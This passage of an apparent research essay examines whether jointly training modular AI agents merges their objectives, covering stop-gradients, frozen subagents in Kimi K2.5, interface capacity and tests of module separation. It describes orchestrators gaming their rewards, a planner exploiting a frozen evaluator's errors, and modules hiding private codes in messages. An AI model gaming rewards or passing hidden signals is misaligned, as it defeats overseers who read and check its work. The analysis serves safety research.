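The paper's headline gains of 3.1 and 4.4 percentage points match its results with Mistral. Most of the 4.4 came from one set of arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.7%. The other two new benchmarks improved by 1.0 point or less. But MOAT led on all six benchmarks with all three models, and extra separate training for the same number of passes through the data didn't produce the same improvement.

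Adapting the planner seems to have mattered most. With Llama, the full method averaged 46.8 on two web benchmarks. It averaged 44.2 without the planning stage, about the same as separate training, and 46.2 without the grounding stage.

Lower perplexity doesn't explain all of the gains. With Mistral, perplexity fell by 27% on maths but by less than 1% on question answering, yet accuracy on the familiar question-answering benchmark rose by 6.7 points. Zhu and colleagues also give a proof that neither stage can make the system worse. The proof treats lower perplexity as equivalent to higher reward because the two are correlated, but a correlation doesn't guarantee that reward rises whenever perplexity falls.

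MOAT gives each agent its own loss and never passes a gradient between agents, but both losses fall when the grounding agent assigns higher probability to the correct tool calls. The objectives have therefore largely merged, much as they do when developers design local rewards to track a system's overall score.

The agents' functions could also merge. The planner's reward doesn't require its subgoals to be readable, or to leave the choice of tool to the grounding agent. A planner that wrote the correct calculator request into its subgoals would get very low perplexity while doing the grounding agent's job. Zhu and colleagues read the outputs and judged that both agents had become better at their own jobs. Pairing the tuned planner with a different grounding agent would be a stricter check, because it would show whether the subgoals had become clearer or merely suited the original grounding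 agent.

### Replacing a team with one model

Developers can also remove the boundaries by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the results of a larger system. Gao and colleagues trained a policy on choices made with the help of a world model and a critic, and the policy then did nearly as well without them. Guan and colleagues describe an older example from driving, Learning by Cheating, in which a teacher learns to drive with direct access to the simulator's true state, and a student that sees only camera images learns to copy the teacher.

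*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists a recent method that trains a single language model to play two roles. The roles may look separate in a transcript, but every update to one changes the parameters the other uses.

Unlike joint fine-tuning, distillation leaves the original modules unchanged. A bus company could run a single distilled planner to save money and keep the old predictor and evaluator to check the planner's timetables. But the distilled planner would not have to write out a forecast before choosing a timetable, so the company would lose the record of what the planner had taken into account.

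### When training everything together fails

Joint training can also work much worse than separate training. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) built a module with 94 adjustable numbers to copy one of ten symbols from its input to its output. A single module learned this easily. When modules were chained and trained together, each added module made training take about ten times as long. With five modules, eight of ten runs hadn't succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

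An even simpler chain shows how this can happen. Let one module multiply its input by $u$ and the next multiply the result by $v$. To copy the input correctly, each number should be 1. The shared loss and its gradient for $u$ are

$$L=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=(uv-1)\,v$$

The gradient for $u$ is multiplied by $v$, so it is small if the other module hasn't learned much. With $N$ modules that all start at 0.1, each gradient is about $0.1^{N-1}$, and every extra module makes it ten times smaller. (Glasmachers' training method partly corrects for small gradients, so this can't be the whole explanation for the slowdown.)

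The gradient can also move a module away from its intended function. Starting from $u=0.1$ and $v=-0.2$, joint training moves both to about $-1$. Each module then reverses the sign of its input, but the chain as a whole still copies correctly. Glasmachers notes more generally that end-to-end training does not force a module to learn the role its designer intended.

In another of his experiments, which resembles the bus agent, a simulated robot had to program five moves in advance to reach a goal. A predictor module learned to predict the results of moves, and a planner module chose moves using those predictions. Each learned well if the other was already trained, but when they learned together, only 47 of 100 runs succeeded. In the other 53, the robot settled on turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. The planner needed good predictions to find the goal, but the predictor couldn't learn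 where the goal was until the planner explored. Blocking gradients wouldn't have helped, because the planner's loss never updated the predictor.

Joint training can also leave some parts untrained. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, studied groups of networks that classify images by combining their predictions. They varied a number $\lambda$ between 0, where each network learns from its own errors, and 1, where all of them learn only from the errors of the combined prediction:

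$$L_\lambda=\lambda\,D(p\,\|\,\bar q)+(1-\lambda)\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M D(p\,\|\,q_j)$$

$D$ measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer $p$, $q_j$ is the prediction of network $j$, and $\bar q$ is the combined prediction.

| Group | Error, separate training | Error, half and half | Error, fully joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 larger networks | 17.8% | 18.8% | 22.1% |
| 8 medium networks | 19.9% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
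| 16 smaller networks | 25.0% | 23.5% | 29.6% |

In the fully joint groups, whichever network was ahead after three passes through the data went on to dominate. A single confident network can reduce the combined error almost by itself, leaving the others little to learn from. Some barely changed from their random starting values. Very small networks, however, benefited from joint training. On an easier dataset, 256 tiny networks had an error of 16.3% when trained separately and 10.3% when trained almost fully jointly, close to the 10.2% of one large network with the same number of parameters.

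Webb and colleagues found that joint training helped most when the individual networks were weak, which counts against any claim that more capacity always favours joint training. But their finding doesn't directly test Shah's view, because each network in the group performs the whole task, so even the separately trained ones are small end-to-end systems.

Glasmachers' results are old and come from toy problems, and he offered them as a warning, not as proof that end-to-end training would fail on real problems. They probably bear more on the order of training than on whether to train jointly at all. His remedy was to train the simple modules first. The developers of UniAD and MOAT also start with separate training and then tune the parts together. This is good engineering, but separately trained modules are most likely to lose their separation when they are later tuned together.

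### General models and teams of agents

Today's general models support Shah's side in one important way. A single network now converses, translates and writes code, and developers didn't have to assemble it from separate services. Even in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 working alone averaged 60.2 on the familiar tasks and 67.1 on the new ones, ahead of every tuned pair. But all three tuned pairs beat it by 10 to 12 points on one web-navigation benchmark, although they used much smaller models.

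After GPT-4 appeared, commentators argued about what it meant for Drexler's prediction of many separate services. One pointed out that its millions of copies had the same weights and memories, so counting them as separate AIs was misleading. Another replied that each copy still performed a bounded task on request and that the copies weren't coordinating. Both arguments seem right, because the first is about how developers train the model and the second about how people use it.

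Developers also combine general models into teams. According to Zhang, the company Moonshot reported that its Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps, and that K2.6 could direct 300 through 4,000. Anthropic has described sixteen copies of Claude building a C compiler together. These teams fit Shah's later view that structured systems are the first to handle the hardest tasks. They divide work as Drexler's services do, but he expected components with focused skills, while a team of Claudes uses copies of one general model.

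It is less clear whether developers train such teams as a unit. Moonshot says it trains the coordinating agent while keeping the subagents frozen. The public documents for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code don't disclose whether coordination is a training target. Among the research entries Zhang collected, ten used a reward shared by the whole team, four used individual rewards, and fifteen used a hybrid. Zhang cautions that the collection isn't representative of the field, but it suggests that many researchers who train teams now give the agents a reward that is at least partly shared.

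Shared rewards have a drawback that may slow this down. If every agent gets the same credit for a result, the reward carries little information about which of them earned it, and the problem gets worse as teams grow. Developers may therefore keep some individual rewards even if they don't care about safety.

### Integration and long-term goals

Developers face pressure to integrate modules, but that isn't evidence that integrated systems will pursue a single long-term goal. UniAD's modules learn to improve one plan, which covers the next few seconds of driving. MOAT's agents learn to produce correct tool calls for one task at a time. In both cases, developers have merged objectives without rewarding the system for long-term outcomes.

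Drexler argues that when a task is limited in scope and duration, pursuing long-term aims such as gaining resources is wasted effort that training can suppress. A translation system has no use for more power once it has translated the sentence. This protection is missing in another of his examples, where developers let a system act on the internet and reward it for the net flow of money into certain accounts. The system could profit by betting against a company and then crashing a power grid. The danger comes from the open-ended reward, and splitting the system into modules wouldn't remove it.

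A bounded task can still lead to a dangerous plan. In the discussion of Shah's summary, a critic imagined a planning service that thinks for an hour about how to cure cancer and proposes something that would kill everyone. Shah accepted that harmful subgoals could appear in the plan even if the service had none of its own. He thought this would be easier to deal with, since people could read the plan before anyone carried it out, but he admitted he couldn't say exactly why. His answer works only if the plan stays readable, and joint training can make it less so.

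Shah expected integration to win, but he thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would remain specialised for bounded tasks and wouldn't search broadly for long-term plans. He still worried that a network might learn to run its own search in pursuit of a goal that nobody had chosen. The gains in driving and tool use come from short tasks, so they don't show whether this would happen. A team that developers reward for the result of thousands of steps would be a better test, since training could then reinforce early actions, such as acquiring extra access, that help only much later.

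## Blocking gradients, freezing modules and narrowing interfaces

Developers who keep training a modular agent can still put barriers between its parts by blocking gradients at an interface, freezing a module, or limiting what information an interface can carry.

Freezing protects the modules that are frozen, while a stop-gradient protects only the modules upstream of it. In the bus agent, the planner comes first, then the predictor, then the evaluator. If the developer freezes the predictor and evaluator, the gradient of the planner's loss can still pass back through both, so the planner can still learn how to change a timetable to get a higher score. A stop-gradient on the forecast would instead keep that loss from changing the predictor, which could still learn from the city's records. But the gradient wouldn't reach the planner either, so the planner would have to learn by reinforcement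 learning. The evaluator is downstream of the forecast, so the loss could still change it.

### Knowledge insulation

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds vision-language-action models. Each starts with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web. Developers then add a smaller module, the action expert, which produces the robot's movements. The action expert starts from random parameters, so the gradients it sends back into the vision-language model early in training are mostly noise.

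In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that training the two together in the ordinary way made robots worse at following instructions. When they told a robot running an earlier model, π0, to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead.

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, cuts the only path by which the action expert's loss could reach the vision-language model. The two modules meet in the attention layers of a transformer. In such a layer, each token (a small piece of the input) has a query, a key and a value. Its output is a weighted average of values, with more weight on tokens whose keys match its query. Action tokens can draw on the vision-language model's tokens, but not the reverse. For an action token with query $q$, the insulated layer computes

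$$e=\sum_{j\in B}p_j\,\mathrm{sg}(v_j)+\sum_{j\in A}p_j\,v_j$$

Here $B$ is the set of vision-language tokens, $A$ is the set of action tokens and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The weight $p_j$ is proportional to $\exp(q\cdot \mathrm{sg}(k_j))$ for tokens in $B$ and to $\exp(q\cdot k_j)$ for tokens in $A$. The stop-gradient has to apply to the keys $k_j$ as well as the values $v_j$. If it applied only to the values, the action loss could still change the vision-language model by increasing the attention that some of its tokens receive.

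With the cut in place, the action expert's loss no longer trains the vision-language model to represent the information a robot needs. If the model's features leave out how far a drawer is open, the action expert can't recover it, however long it trains. Driess and colleagues therefore consider the cut sensible only if the vision-language model also learns to predict actions. They convert each short sequence of movements into discrete tokens and train the model to predict them as it would predict words. They use these tokens only for training because generating them is slow. An earlier model took about three quarters of a second to generate one second of movement this way.

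The action expert's loss now updates only the action expert, so the weight on that loss matters much less than $\lambda$ did for the bus evaluator. Making the weight ten times larger wouldn't affect the vision-language model.

The experiments had robots put household items in a drawer, clear tables and fold shirts. In the drawer task, π0 and the model without the gradient cut both had trouble following instructions, and the insulated model followed them better. On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. Predicting both kinds of action increased the computation for training by about 20%, but the faster learning more than made up for this.

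The 7.5-fold speed-up over π0 is weak evidence that the stop-gradient helps, because π0 also lacks the action tokens. The insulated model learned about as fast as a model that used only action tokens and had no action expert, so the tokens probably account for most of the speed-up.

Driess and colleagues also preserved language following without the stop-gradient, by mixing general image-and-text data into the training. That version followed instructions well on table clearing and with unfamiliar objects. The extra data pulls the vision-language model back towards its original task, much as the bus evaluator's own loss pulls its score back towards the truth, whereas the stop-gradient blocks the gradients that would push the model away from that task.

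Freezing the vision-language model completely worked badly, with performance as low as 0%, because the model had never learned from robot data. But *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 kept its vision-language model frozen and scored 93.3% on following instructions, compared with 46.6% for the previous version. NVIDIA also changed the model, the training data and the objectives between the two versions, so freezing may explain little of the improvement.

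### What still changes a shielded module

A stop-gradient protects a module from other modules' losses, but the module's own loss can still change it. *AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on robot data for 1,500 steps, without mixing in any questions about images. The table shows how well the model could still answer such questions afterwards.

| Training | Correct answers |
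|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.15% |
| No barrier | 57.36% |
| Stop-gradient, with action tokens | 59.61% |
| Gradient projection | 60.23% |

The stop-gradient version avoided about four fifths of the damage. The rest must have come from the vision-language model's own training on action tokens, since no other gradient reached it. But the comparison overstates the stop-gradient's benefit. Singh also gave the vision-language model a learning rate four times smaller than in the version with no barrier, and smaller steps would have reduced the damage anyway.

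The cut also kept the action expert's loss higher than it was without a barrier. Singh's alternative, gradient projection, is meant to avoid this by letting most of the action gradient through. Before robot training, it records the average and spread of each layer's activity on 3,000 image questions. During training, it calculates a second gradient that would restore those statistics. Where the two gradients conflict, it applies gradient surgery to the action gradient. About half the layers had a conflict at any given step, but the surgery removed only 0.62% of the gradient's squared length on average. Training took about 40% longer.

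Projection preserved the old skill slightly better than the stop-gradient did, but it separates the objectives much less, because it removes only one direction per layer and the action loss still trains the vision-language model in all the others. Singh tested only predictions on recorded data, so neither method controlled a robot.

### Later use of the cut

Knowledge insulation spread quickly. Physical Intelligence used it again in π0.6, according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026). In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it for simulated laboratory robots that pour liquids and heat beakers. They first trained the vision-language model on action tokens, written subtasks and questions about images, and only then attached the action expert. Their system succeeded 71.1% of the time and the next best 63.3%, but the two differ in much more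 than the stop-gradient.

Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, ran a cleaner test on a two-armed robot by varying the gradient cut separately from training the model to write out its next subtask, such as "pick up plate". Each success rate comes from 150 attempts at six tasks.

| | With the cut | Without the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to write subtasks | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| Not trained to write subtasks | 26.0% | 17.3% |

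Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the difference in the top row could easily be chance. The larger difference in the bottom row is more convincing. Writing subtasks may have kept the model's language skills in use, so that the cut had less to protect. This would fit what Driess and colleagues found with image-and-text data.

If much of the damage comes from attaching an untrained module, developers could also train that module first, as *APT* (2026) describes. On a test that changed the objects' positions or the tasks, its two versions averaged 19% and 27%, compared with 11% for the insulated π0.5 and 0% for π0. The version that averaged 27% also fine-tuned the vision-language model. A barrier may therefore matter for performance mainly while the new module is still poorly trained.

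### When one stop-gradient decides the outcome

An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, added a module to a robot model to predict where the gripper would next touch something. The module read the vision-language model's features through a stop-gradient, and a "bridge" passed some of the module's features to the action expert. This setup raised the success rate on simulated tasks from 93.1% to 96.2%. In an earlier setup without the stop-gradient, the same kind of module lowered the rate to 85.5% overall and to 62% on the tasks that depended most on the instruction.

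The stop-gradient didn't keep the rest of the system independent of the new module. An and colleagues tested this by replacing the features on the bridge with zeros after training. If the bridge had started with zero weights, little changed, because it had never grown strong enough to matter. If it had started with random weights, success on the instruction-dependent tasks fell by 28 percentage points in a preliminary experiment. The action expert had come to depend on the module, a case of co-adaptation that occurred even though the stop-gradient was working as designed. An and colleagues describe no second stop-gradient on the bridge, so the action loss could presumably train the new module too. They ran each version only once, which makes the smaller differences between versions unreliable.

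SimSiam, which Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He introduced in 2020, trains an image network on two altered copies of each photograph. A small extra network uses the image network's output for one copy to predict its output for the other, and a stop-gradient treats the second output as a fixed target. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient, the image network's output collapsed to the same constant for every image. This minimized the loss, because a constant is perfectly predictable, but the output carried no information about the photograph.

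The constant output would also have minimised the loss with the stop-gradient in place, but training didn't reach it. SimSiam passes both copies through the same network, so this result doesn't show separate modules merging, but it does suggest a risk for modules that developers train to agree. If gradients flowed both ways between the bus predictor and the evaluator, and the loss rewarded only agreement, both could learn to give the same forecast for every timetable.

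### Frozen subagents in Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot, describes using freezing to train teams of agents. An orchestrator divides a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, and the training objective excludes the record of what the frozen subagents did. The orchestrator receives a subagent's answer as an observation, like the results of a web search.

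The report gives two reasons for this, neither of them about safety. The first is that credit is hard to assign, because a team can reach the right answer despite a subagent's mistake, or the wrong one even though most subagents did well. The second is that training everything together is unstable. On broad search tasks, the team scored 79.0% on a measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster.

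The subagents' weights come from "fixed intermediate policy checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The report doesn't specify which model, but says that training began with small subagents and moved to larger ones. Zhang notes that Moonshot's public documents don't give enough detail to reproduce the full method.

How long the separation lasts depends partly on where the subagents' weights come from. If they come from an earlier stage of the orchestrator's own training, the subagents and the orchestrator behave much alike from the start. If developers later replace the frozen copies with newer checkpoints, the subagents also gain whatever the orchestrator has learned in the meantime. The orchestrator and subagents would then change together, even though each subagent stays frozen while in use.

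Modules can also be frozen for convenience. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that trains its orchestrator on a single graphics processor and calls GPT-4o mini over the internet to do the work. Leaving the large model unchanged reduces the computation needed for training.

### How a trained module can exploit a frozen one

Freezing the subagents didn't stop Kimi's orchestrator from gaming its reward, which had three parts:

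$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term rewards a good final result. Moonshot added the first, which rewards creating subagents, because orchestrators tended to do all the work themselves, a common failure according to Kimi's announcement of the model. But this reward encouraged the orchestrator to create many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot included the middle term, which rewards finished subtasks, to prevent this. An orchestrator could presumably game that term too, by assigning trivial subtasks, and Moonshot reduced both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training.

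Moonshot also limited the number of steps on the slowest path through the work. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, that path has 31 steps. Splitting the longest job into two parallel halves of 15 steps shortens the path to 16, but adding ten idle subagents does not shorten it.

A frozen module's own mistakes give the trained one something else to exploit. Let $x$ be how far the bus planner goes in cancelling unpopular routes, where $x=0$ is the level that suits riders best. The true value of a timetable is $-\tfrac12x^2$, but the frozen evaluator slightly overrates cancellations and gives a score of

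$$v(x)=-\tfrac12x^2+2x$$

The score is highest at $x=2$. A planner that starts at $x=0$ and trains against this evaluator raises its score from 0 to 2, while the true value of its timetables falls from 0 to −2. The evaluator's parameters never change, so a developer who checks only whether the evaluator has drifted will miss the problem.

Freezing the evaluator keeps the planner's loss from increasing the evaluator's error, but it also keeps the evaluator from correcting that error. New ratings of the planner's timetables would show that riders dislike the extra cancellations, and training on those ratings would remove the $2x$. Developers could alternate, training the planner against a frozen evaluator for a while and then updating the evaluator on its own loss with new ratings.

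The planner can find such errors using only the evaluator's scores, through reinforcement learning, although a gradient makes the search much faster. An orchestrator could exploit subagents the same way through ordinary text. Suppose a frozen subagent tends to skip its checks when a request mentions a tight deadline. If skipping checks makes the team faster without lowering its measured score, training will favour an orchestrator that mentions deadlines.

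### How much an interface can carry

Developers can also limit what passes between modules in the forward direction, where neither stop-gradients nor freezing has any effect. If a message $m$ can take $k$ different values, then the information it carries about the sender's input $x$ has an upper limit:

$$I(x;m)\le \log_2 k\ \text{bits}$$

| Interface | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | 1 bit |
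| Grade from 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One 16-bit number | 16 bits |
| Text of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 1,560 bits |
| Vector of 2,560 numbers, 16 bits each | 40,960 bits |

The last row is the size of the vector that the vision-language model in LabVLA produces for each input token. Knowledge insulation therefore blocks learning in one direction across a very wide interface. The action expert can use any information in those vectors, just as the label modules in the leakage experiments used whatever information was in the concept scores.

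These are upper limits, and most messages carry far less information, but modules could use the spare capacity for a private code. For example, the last three digits of a waiting-time forecast of 12.4371 minutes could encode which route the planner should cut. Rounding the forecast to whole minutes from 0 to 59 removes those digits and leaves less than 6 bits. Many small messages can still carry a lot of information together, with up to 100 bits in a hundred yes-or-no labels.

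Narrowing an interface limits how much information a message can carry, but joint training can still change what the message means. A single bit labelled "safe" could come to mean "the planner will score well", and even that one bit would be enough to do harm. The translator that used "punk" for "child" showed a similar weakness in text.

Performance can favor either a narrower or a wider interface. An and colleagues passed the action expert a vector from the middle of their new module instead of its final map of where the gripper would touch, because they reasoned that the map gives a location but discards the other information behind it. When they gave a model the correct map as an extra input image, its success rate fell from 94.0% to 88.3%. They suggest that the map gave the model a shortcut that competed with the instruction.

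Readable interfaces can be useful too. Kadam and Parsa describe robot systems in which one model draws a path on an image and a separately trained model follows it. These paths are easy to label, so developers can train the first model on cheap data from other settings. In the experiments by Choghari and colleagues, a robot making breakfast never succeeded when it wrote its own subtasks. When a person supplied them one at a time, it succeeded in 76% of attempts. With the same help, a robot that hadn't trained on subtasks succeeded in 16%.

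A person could take over in that experiment because the interface was in plain language. But the action module receives the vision-language model's internal features as well as the subtask, so someone who reads "pick up plate" sees only a small part of what passes between the two modules.

### Training with varied partners

A private code is useful only if the receiving module can decode it. Developers can make such codes less useful by training each module with several partners and switching between them at random.

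Suppose the bus developers use a shared reward, and the predictor could end a forecast with the word "roughly" to signal that a route should be cancelled. The signal gains 5 points if the planner knows the code and loses 1 point if the planner takes the word literally. With $N$ planners, only one of which knows the code, the average gain is

$$\frac{5-(N-1)}{N}$$

The code gains 5 points every time with one planner, but it gains nothing on average with six and loses 0.4 points with ten. Plain forecasts work with every planner, so training with several planners favours them.

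The calculation assumes that the other planners don't learn the code. If all ten keep training with the same predictor, they may all learn it, and the developers will have spread the code instead of preventing it. Developers therefore need to freeze the partners or have them learn from separate predictors. The partners also need to behave differently from one another. Ten planners that start from one language model might all respond to an odd phrase in the same way, and using ten would then be little better than using one.

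DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind used a version of this method in 2021 for Overcooked, a game in which players cook together. They trained a varied group of partners, froze them at several levels of skill, then trained a new agent to play with all of them. The new agent cooperated better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves did. The researchers wanted an agent that could work with strangers, but training with varied partners also discourages codes that only one partner understands. Kimi's switch from small to large subagents gave its orchestrator some variety in partners too, although Moonshot made the switch for efficiency and the subagents may have had much in common.

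The drawback of training a predictor with many planners is that legitimate adaptation also becomes less rewarding. If one planner always misreads forecasts for a certain bridge, a predictor that trains only with that planner can learn to spell those forecasts out more carefully, but a predictor that trains with ten planners gains less from doing this.

### Barriers chosen for performance

Developers adopted most of these barriers because they made robots follow instructions better or made training more stable. This is mildly encouraging for safety. Developers under commercial pressure are more likely to keep a barrier that improves the product than one that makes it worse, and these results count against the idea that letting gradients flow everywhere is always best.

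But the same motive can also lead developers to remove a barrier. NVIDIA froze the vision-language model in GR00T N1.5, then unfroze its top four layers in N1.6. Singh designed gradient projection so that gradients from the action loss could reach the vision-language model again without making its answers worse. A developer who uses a stop-gradient only because a new module starts out untrained has little reason to keep it once the module performs well.

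The experiments also measured task success and whether old skills survived. These measurements are evidence about whether a module still does its job, but they don't show whether the whole system acts on one goal. In an insulated robot model, both modules learn to imitate the same human demonstrations, one in tokens and the other in continuous movements, so their separate losses train nearly the same behaviour. Kimi's subagents can't learn from the team's reward, but they carry out the plans of an orchestrator that does. A team like that could pursue a single goal effectively with all its subagents frozen.

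Barriers within training also don't prevent researchers from choosing a design by how well the whole system performs. An and colleagues compared four ways of connecting their new module, all with the stop-gradient in place, and recommended the one that gave the whole system the highest success rate.

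## Testing whether separation survives later training

Developers who fine-tune a modular agent can check afterwards whether its modules are still separate. Several existing tests could help, although researchers mostly designed them for other purposes and tried them on small networks. A result from the fine-tuned agent alone is hard to interpret, so developers should save a copy of the agent before fine-tuning and run each test on both versions.

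### Removing a module

In an ablation test, the tester switches off one part of a system and measures which tasks it then performs worse. Rossigneux and Haroun did this with image classifiers whose layers they had divided into four groups of neurons. They assigned each class of images to the group that most often had the strongest response to it. They then switched off one group at a time and compared how much accuracy fell on that group's classes with how much it fell on the others.

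The table compares the competing groups with an ordinary network and with a "clustered" network, whose training concentrates connections within groups. Losses are in percentage points. The last column is an effective number of groups, which equals 4 when all four groups own the same number of classes.

| Network | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Groups owning classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
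| Competing groups | Middle | 22.4 | 11.4 | 3.99 |
| Clustered | Middle | 37.4 | 15.5 | 2.48 |
| Ordinary | Middle | 32.2 | 21.6 | 3.39 |
| Competing groups | Later | 27.3 | 9.2 | 3.99 |
| Clustered | Later | 24.5 | 10.6 | 1.71 |
| Ordinary | Later | 19.9 | 13.1 | 3.32 |

In the middle layer, the gap between own and other classes was barely larger for the competing groups than for the ordinary network. Almost any division into groups will show some gap, because the tester first picks the classes that activate a group most and then checks whether those classes depend on it. Ablation is therefore evidence of separation only if the gap clearly exceeds what an arbitrary division produces. The clustered network has a large gap in both layers, but 86 of the 100 classes belonged to one group in the later layer, so the classes were hardly divided among the groups there.

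Ablation can't distinguish a module that never mattered from one whose function another module now performs. The policy that Gao and colleagues trained could eventually act almost as well without its world model and critic, so removing them at that point would have had little effect, even though the policy had learned from them.

The method of removal can also affect the result. If the tester replaces every forecast in the bus agent with zero minutes, the agent might fail only because it has never received such a forecast. Substituting a forecast from another day, chosen at random, would avoid this.

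### Finding a function in the weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, introduced a way to find which individual weights a network needs for a particular function:

1. Train the network normally, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight $w_i$ a switch $b_i$, which is 1 (keep the weight) with probability $\sigma(l_i)$ and 0 otherwise. At first, this probability is 0.9.
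3. Train only the numbers $l_i$, on examples of one function, with a penalty for keeping weights: $$L_{\text{function}}(w_1b_1,\dots,w_Nb_N)+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half. This selection is the mask.
5. Run the network with only those weights, and then with only the others.

In one experiment, a simple network learned to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. It learned addition twice, in mostly different weights, instead of learning it once and reusing it. With only the weights selected for the first pair, the network got 100% of the first pair's sums right and 1% of the second's. With those weights removed, it got 20% of the first pair's sums right and 94% of the second's.

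Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add and multiply using the same inputs and outputs, and found that the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. They concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the functions are. This suggests that a planner in a modular agent could learn its own copy of forecasting while leaving the predictor unchanged.

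A variant of the method finds weights that only one task needs. With image classifiers, the researchers trained one mask on all ten classes and another with one class left out. The second mask sharply reduced accuracy on the missing class but barely affected the rest. For example, without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

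Masks can be misleading because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. With millions of weights to keep or remove, this training might assemble a function that the network never used. A sensible control is to train the same kind of mask on a network that never learned the function. Csordás and colleagues also caution that it's unclear how much sharing to expect, so they rely mainly on how performance changes when they remove weights.

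### Replacing a module

If a predictor only forecasts, another accurate predictor that never trained with the same planner should be able to take its place. Let $S_{ij}$ be the agent's score with planner $i$ and predictor $j$, where 0 means the version from before joint fine-tuning and 1 means the version from after it. The part of the gain that depends on keeping the two fine-tuned modules together is

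$$I=S_{11}+S_{00}-S_{10}-S_{01}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the score from 60 to 70. If both mixed pairs score 65, then $I=0$, and each fine-tuned module also improves the score when paired with the other's old version. If both mixed pairs score 50, then $I=30$, and the modules have come to depend on each other.

Substituting a predictor trained elsewhere from scratch is a stricter test than substituting the saved copy, because fine-tuning started from that copy and may have kept its quirks. But two predictors trained on the same records could make the same mistakes. If both underestimate delays on the bridge, a planner that has learned to add ten minutes will work with either one, and the test won't detect the planner's dependence on that error.

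The test also needs an interface with a fixed meaning, such as a forecast in minutes, which means the same thing whichever predictor produces it. Two networks trained from different random starts will usually arrange their internal vectors differently. If the interface passed those vectors, swapping one network for the other would break the agent even if the modules had stayed separate.

With concept models, the tester can replace predicted concepts with the true ones, as Koh and colleagues did. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, this raised the accuracy of a model that passes on yes-or-no concepts from 62.0% to 75.1% on a set of 100 image classes. The accuracy of a model that passes on continuous scores fell sharply, which is a sign of leakage.

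### Training on meaningless labels

The same paper describes a more drastic test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a bus might get the labels for a tulip. The labels keep their frequencies and combinations but no longer carry information about their images. The tester then retrains the model and checks whether it can still classify new images. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy with 100 classes.

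The model with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%. The model with continuous scores reached 65.3%, slightly more than the 64.8% it reached with the correct labels. This model calculates hundreds of scores from the features of a large pretrained network, and even meaningless scores can preserve enough of those features to identify the class. A third design, which models how concepts occur together, scored 5.0%.

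Shuffling tests a design and its training method, not a particular set of weights, because the tester has to train a new model. A high score shows that the interface can carry the answer without meaningful concepts, but it doesn't prove that the original model, trained on correct labels, ignored the concepts. A score at chance suggests that the interface doesn't carry the answer this way, but a module could still attach extra signals to concepts that do carry information.

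### Changing what a module's actions do

Kenton and colleagues turned their definition of an agent into a procedure. The experimenter changes the rule that links one variable to another, lets the system learn again (since a policy can't adapt once training ends), and checks whether its behaviour changes.

The simplest example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse learns to choose right. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the opposite way, the mouse learns to choose left.

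To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter then gives it cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse no longer has reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. The full procedure repeats such tests for every pair of variables while holding the other rules fixed.

The procedure can separate an actor from a critic. Suppose the first of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and the experimenter then swaps the rewards. If the critic can't relearn, the actor keeps choosing the first action because the critic still rates it higher. If only the critic can relearn, it lowers its rating of the first action, but the actor doesn't switch. The actor switches only when both can relearn. The procedure therefore finds two agents, one that chooses highly rated actions and one that learns to rate actions accurately.

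But if the experimenter records only the actions, states and rewards, and not the critic's ratings, the same procedure finds one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, though the second is less detailed.

The procedure also requires a lot of retraining, and its guarantee assumes that every agent responds optimally to each change. The paper's examples are small causal diagrams worked by hand. A large network might fail to adapt because it learned too slowly, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the network's objective did not depend on the outcome.

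### The bus agent before and after fine-tuning

Suppose the bus planner proposes twenty timetables each morning, the predictor forecasts the result of each, and the evaluator's scores determine which one the city uses. The developer then fine-tunes all three modules on riders' approval. The table shows what each test might find if the modules were separate before fine-tuning but merged during it.

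| Test | Before | After | What has merged |
|---|---|---|---|
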